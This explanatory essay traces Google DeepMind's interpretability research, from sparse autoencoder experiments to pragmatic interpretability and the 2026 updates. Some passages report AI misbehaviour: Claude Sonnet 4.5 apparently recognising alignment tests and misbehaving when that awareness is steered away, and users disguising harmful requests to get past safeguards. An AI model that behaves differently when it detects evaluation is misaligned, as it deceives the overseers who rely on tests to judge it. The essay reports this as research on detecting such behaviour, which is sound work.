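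Smith also came to doubt that superposition was natural in this setting. If a language model has separate circuits for two tasks that rarely appear in the same text, the circuits can share dimensions with little interference, because they are seldom active together. But the variables within a single circuit are in use at the same time, so overlaps between them would cause interference whenever the model performed the task. A Tracr model performs one task on every input, so it has no second circuit to share dimensions with. On this view, superposition depends on tasks being rare, and compressing a one-task program creates a kind of overlap that a language model would be unlikely to learn.

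The argument is theoretical, and Smith didn't test it. But it bears on a project that others might well have tried, because in January 2024 Anthropic had invited outside researchers to build a toy model without superposition, compress it into a smaller one and study the errors. Smith suggested studying models trained on well-studied toy tasks instead, such as Othello-GPT, which predicts moves in the board game Othello.

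### Having a language model explain the features

Without known answers, researchers usually judge a feature by reading the text that activates it most, which is slow and subjective. Auto-interp uses a language model instead. Lieberum gave Gemini Ultra passages on which a feature fired strongly and asked for the common pattern. The model then used its explanation to predict the feature's strength on each token of new text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score measures how well the predictions match the real strengths. Testing the explanation this way is essential because a language model will produce one for almost any set of passages, even if it is a bad one.

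Gemini's predictions were poorly calibrated. It almost always answered 0 or 10, which made the scores noisy. It was good at explaining features that respond to a single token but struggled with those that depend on several earlier words, especially distant ones. Adly Templeton of Anthropic had warned the team that if a new SAE design learned more single-token features and fewer subtle ones, its auto-interp score could rise even though it had become less useful. Lieberum hadn't seen this happen but thought it plausible, and planned to keep measuring the scores without drawing strong conclusions from them.

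The snippet's most entertaining result was Gemini's explanation of a feature in a one-layer model that the authors could not explain themselves. According to this explanation, the feature fires after the word "why", or after a possessive pronoun and a noun, especially a noun for a group or organisation. The authors admitted in a footnote that they had tried for only 30 seconds, and some of the example numbers cited in Gemini's explanation were wrong. Lieberum gave no score for how well the explanation predicted the feature on new text, so the example shows that a model can suggest patterns people miss at a glance, but it doesn't establish that this explanation was right.

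In the team's 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also argued that the usual practice of averaging scores equally over all features can be misleading, because some features fire far more often than others. They imagined an SAE in which most features each detect one specific pair of tokens, while the few remaining features reconstruct everything else in an uninterpretable way. If 99,000 pair detectors score 1 and 1,000 other features score 0, the average is 0.99. But if a typical token activates one pair detector and 500 of the others, researchers can make sense of almost none of the features active on that token.

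Their alternative weights each feature's score s by how often it fires, p:

weighted score = Σ p_i s_i / Σ p_i

In this example it comes to 1/501, or about 0.002. L0 alone doesn't show the problem, because one feature that fires on every token adds as much to it as a hundred features that each fire on 1% of tokens. The team therefore tried an extra penalty on features that fire often. The penalty removed most of these features and made reconstruction slightly worse, but the weighted scores stayed the same or improved. McDougall and colleagues later used a version of this penalty in Gemma Scope 2.

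### Tools for JAX

All of this work requires access to a model's activations while the model is running, which is awkward in JAX because JAX compiles a model before running it. Kramár described tools that let researchers step through the activations in an ordinary Python loop and read or replace each one, for example to add a steering vector or insert an SAE. The tools patch the model's code as it loads, so researchers don't have to maintain their own copy. A separate technique made compilation several times faster for medium-sized models. Kramár wrote in April that the team was looking into releasing the software, and a reader asked about its plans in the comments. The team released it as the Mishax library on 31 July 2024, the same day as Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), says that Mishax enabled much of the interpretability work behind that project. Google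 DeepMind's *Mishax* documentation advises patching sparingly, since careless use can make code harder to maintain.

### How much a failed replication proves

A first positive finding only has to show that something can work. The anger feature showed that an SAE feature can steer a model, and later failures with other features don't undo that. Anthropic made a broader claim, that ghost grads beat resampling, which a replication could test. Rajamanoharan's results on many models are good evidence that the advantage wasn't general. They don't show that Anthropic's measurements were wrong, because the two teams had different training setups and the bug in Anthropic's code may have made ghost grads look better than the published recipe was.

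Negative results are harder to generalise from. Smith said that the problems with Tracr were not necessarily insurmountable, and someone may yet find a compression method that preserves the algorithm. His argument about tasks that rarely occur together is more useful to other researchers than the failed attempts alone, because it gives a reason to expect similar methods to fail. Smith and colleagues were equally cautious in 2025 about tests of SAEs on practical tasks, writing that "no individual negative result is a strong update" because it wasn't clear which tasks suited SAEs best. They were more concerned by how few positive results anyone had found.

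## How readers responded and what later work showed

Ten comments appeared under the long post and none under the summary. Apart from the reader who praised the format, most commenters had technical questions or suggestions, some of which the team hadn't tried. On the proposal to average steering vectors over more pairs of prompts, one commenter suggested that averaging and subtracting might help by cancelling out features that fire on most tokens. Another noticed that auto-interp resembles a machine translation technique, in which a system translates a sentence into another language and back to check the result, and pointed the team to a large literature on it, as a journal referee might have. Nobody reported rerunning an experiment, and the only result anyone challenged was the improvement from replacing the encoder.

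By June 2026, according to Google DeepMind's series index, the summary had a score of 73 on LessWrong, a forum that shares posts with the Alignment Forum, and the long post had 80. The team's second update had 117. These scores are totals of readers' votes and are weak evidence of the research's quality, because people can vote for a post that is interesting, clear or by someone they trust without checking its results. The second update probably scored higher partly because it announced a change of strategy, which more readers can follow than a comparison of search algorithms.

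### Whether an informal update counts as research

In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, mapped the safety research that AI companies had published. It counted Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* but not Google DeepMind's progress update. Conmy objected in an online discussion of the results. He listed several papers that IAPS had missed and two blog posts that he considered "of comparable standard" to Anthropic's updates. One was the long post from the April 2024 progress update, and the other described the team's attempt to reverse-engineer how a language model recalls facts.

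The IAPS researchers replied that they had searched a preprint server for keywords in titles and followed the links to papers on each company's website. Neither method had found most of the missing work. They accepted this as a limitation but declined to add the work afterwards, because doing so would be ad hoc and treat the companies inconsistently. They had included Anthropic's updates because Anthropic's website listed them as papers. They said Google DeepMind might have a stricter standard for what it calls a paper, but they preferred to let each company decide.

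This rule is easy to apply, but it partly measures how companies label their work. Anthropic's website puts the heading "Abstract" above an introduction in which the team says it is unlikely ever to write a paper about some of the contents. IAPS therefore counted notes that the team had distinguished from papers, and left out similar notes that Google DeepMind had posted on a forum. The search also missed the gated SAE paper, so the omission should not be read as a judgment on forum posts.

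A more serious objection to forum publishing is that it cuts researchers off from people who know the older literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how this happened in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were already studying the internals of language models when the mechanistic community took up the subject. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers didn't know about it. Some in the mechanistic community argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. When the newcomers began to appear at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing known methods and ignoring better baselines (existing methods used for comparison). *Unboxing the Black Box*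 (2025) gives much the same account.

Formal publication doesn't prevent this, since one of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, about a failure to engage with five years of earlier work, was directed at a paper. Google DeepMind's update draws on earlier work unevenly. Smith took the search algorithm in the encoder snippet from a 2008 paper on signal processing, so he had clearly looked outside the field. The steering snippet credits the method to Turner and colleagues' 2023 blog post, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues on steering vectors.

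In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the replications, negative results and partial results researchers share informally are highly useful for checking published work. They criticise how the field keeps track of these results, which are scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private correspondence. Newcomers can't find them there, administrators may delete them, and researchers get little credit for sharing them. Lan and colleagues propose a platform that would extend LessWrong with shared repositories of experiments, pages collecting the evidence on a particular claim, and visible credit for small contributions. They haven't yet recruited users, so it is unclear whether researchers would use it.

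Their opening example suggests that peer review would not be enough. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of how the same kind of small network works. It took a third paper to show that both were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

A comment under Google DeepMind's second update shows how an informal result can be overlooked. The commenter had found in 2023 that difference-in-means worked very well for both steering and classification, and the result appeared in a LessWrong post and as a single figure in a paper. The method later outperformed SAE features in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. In hindsight, the commenter thought the result might have deserved its own paper. SAE researchers could have been using the method as a baseline all along.

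Critics often fault interpretability research for weak baselines. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on a Stanford University website, partly defends the field. It points out that researchers who work on the later stages of training language models have also had embarrassments, including reports that supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data, but went on to make progress without declaring their field to be in crisis. The comparison is limited because those researchers can usually tell whether a model has improved by testing it on a task, whereas the SAE researchers of 2024 mostly had L0 and loss recovered.

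### What the team put in a paper instead

The gated SAE paper gives a better idea of what the team meant by its "bar for a paper". It covered the same subject as the snippets and had most of the same authors.

In a standard SAE, one calculation decides both whether a feature is active and how strong it is, so the penalty that switches some features off also shrinks the strengths of the others. Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated the two jobs. One path through the encoder, the gate, computes a score for each feature:

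π(x) = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

The other path computes the strength, which counts only if the gate's score is positive:

f(x) = 1[π(x) > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The term 1[π(x) > 0] is one for features whose gate is open and zero for the rest, and ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. The two paths share encoder directions and differ only in scale and offset, which avoids adding many parameters.

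Suppose interference gives a feature a raw score of 0.8 on an input where it is absent, and the feature has a raw score of 3 on an input where it is present. A standard SAE can output 0 for the first input by subtracting 1 from every score, but this also lowers the second output to 2. A gated SAE can subtract 1 only in the gate, which determines whether the feature is active, and leave the strength estimate unchanged, so it outputs 0 and 3.

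Training the gate takes some care, because it switches abruptly between zero and one and so provides no useful gradient. The loss therefore has three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The training loss has three terms. The first is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second applies the sparsity penalty to the gate's positive scores but not to the feature strengths. The third penalizes poor reconstruction from those scores alone, so that the gate learns to detect features that matter. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that this extra task doesn't change the dictionary.

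The team tested gated SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. At many sites, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard ones for comparable reconstruction. Each gated training step takes up to 50% more compute, so the team gave the standard SAEs 50% more features to keep the comparison fair. It also found that correcting a trained standard SAE's shrinkage produced only a small part of the gain.

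Better reconstruction might have made the features less interpretable, so the team ran a blinded study. Raters saw 342 features in random order, without knowing which kind of SAE each came from, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether each was interpretable. The team scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0, and gated features averaged 0.13 higher than standard ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.060). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated features were at least comparable to standard ones, but that they couldn't definitively call them more interpretable.

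The encoder snippet had no such study, because the team thought it would take too much time. The bar for a paper seems to have been largely that it include the obvious check on its main claim, even a time-consuming one. The number of models tested can't have been the difference, because Rajamanoharan had tested ghost grads on several. The check also didn't have to give a clear-cut answer, since the blinded study didn't give one. The paper's evaluations still didn't test whether the features play a causal role in the model, which one of the snippets had begun to do with its steering experiments.

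### The second update

Better SAEs matter only if SAEs are useful in practice, which the team investigated in its second update, published in March 2025. Smith and colleagues tested them on detecting when a user intends harm, including when the user disguises the request to get past a model's safeguards. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations using labelled examples.

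The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data, because it learns from labels and can use every dimension of the activation. They thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. To test this, they trained the classifiers on about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on about 3,850 others from different sources, with different disguises. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

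The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so a perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Those using about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

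Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The SAEs had apparently discarded information that mattered for generalising.

The team gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because other groups had gotten poor results in steering, probing and removing knowledge from models. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. The team still saw some use for them. While preparing the data, it had found an SAE feature for question marks that separated the two classes well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing such flaws also helped the linear probes, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs, though other researchers had shown that simpler methods could find similar flaws. The team also became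 less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform linear probes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a classifier limited to a few features is at a disadvantage however good those features are.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the comments that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and that a negative result was evidence about interpretability in general more than about SAEs. He would have preferred a test in which a person reads the features and tells the classifier which to ignore. His group had done this to remove a known gender bias from a classifier without examples labelled by gender. He acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had since been found to work well on the same task, so the task was easier than he had thought.

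One author replied that probing was only one reason for the change of direction, and that the team disagreed about how much it should count. The author would have accepted slightly worse performance from SAEs, but thought a large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's argument is persuasive about the classifiers limited to a few features, but less so about the probes trained on reconstructions, which had no such limit and still did worse.

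Another reader questioned the choice of task. The labels reflected a human definition of harmful intent, while an SAE is supposed to find the model's own concepts, which might be slightly different. This reader thought it would be more damning if SAEs failed to predict what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse a request.

One reader of the update asked how the team knew that the frequently firing features it was suppressing with its extra penalty weren't a real part of the model's representation. An author agreed that something pathological might be happening, and wrote that the team would probably have checked further if it had been continuing with SAEs, "but we thought it better to release it than not". Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of the penalty, so other researchers now work with SAEs trained on an idea the team had described as a proof of concept. LessWrong's curators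 promoted the whole post, partly because the team had reported negative results and changed course because of them.

### Pragmatic interpretability and the 2026 updates

On 1 December 2025, the team fully explained its turn to pragmatic interpretability in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue for working on problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. They say their 2024 SAE work suffered from significant tactical errors. They had measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. This criticism applies to much of the April 2024 update, including the work on ghost grads and on which dictionary is best.

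Their remedy is the proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes, and checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress. They also want a stronger justification for work on toy models and very small language models, whose quirks may not carry over to larger ones, a requirement that would have applied to several of the 2024 snippets.

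Their main example builds on the steering experiments. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because the model could often tell it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAE features did no better than ordinary steering vectors at this, despite the effort the field had put into them.

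Some readers disliked the new direction. One argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues concede that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven work, but they think it already attracts more people than its value justifies. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability said that "most people pivot quietly" and thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly.

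Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons only partly overlap with those of Google DeepMind's team, which was disappointed with what SAEs had delivered. Lindsey emphasises that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to inspect their activations.

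The larger ambition still has defenders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to blame superposition for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Almost no neurons in the last layer of a well-known image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture that left the model's size and training data unchanged. If this holds for language models too, researchers could study neurons directly and would need SAEs much less. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis in an informal essay, so this dispute, too, is taking place outside formal papers.

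Google DeepMind's team returned to informal publishing in June 2026 with five posts in about a week, most of them labelled as part of a series of "informal research updates". The series index had no sixth post as of 21 June. The 2024 and 2025 updates were bundles of loosely related snippets, but each of these posts covers a single topic and has its own title, score and comments, so readers can find and link to one result without going through several others.

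The subjects have changed even more. None of the five is about SAEs, and several concern Google's own Gemini models. They cover whether models behave worse when they recognise a test, how to find differences between two models, which stage of training gives Gemini its safety properties, why simple filtering of the data for that stage fails, and how to train positive traits into a model using synthetic documents.

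Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* shows how far the team has moved from its 2024 work. An AI agent sends prompts to two models, compares the answers and reports systematic differences. It has access only to the models' outputs, not their activations. In one comparison, it found that when asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about both men and women and varied their names.

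The team tested the agent, a tool for finding unexpected behaviour, on cases where they already knew the right answer. The agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models, and it often discovered behaviours that the researchers had secretly added through instructions. When other researchers had trained a model to assume that every user is a woman, the agent missed that behaviour but found several other differences, such as shorter answers with less formatting. The team blamed the test model, whose training had changed much more than the intended behaviour. Spot checks supported some of the differences the agent reported.
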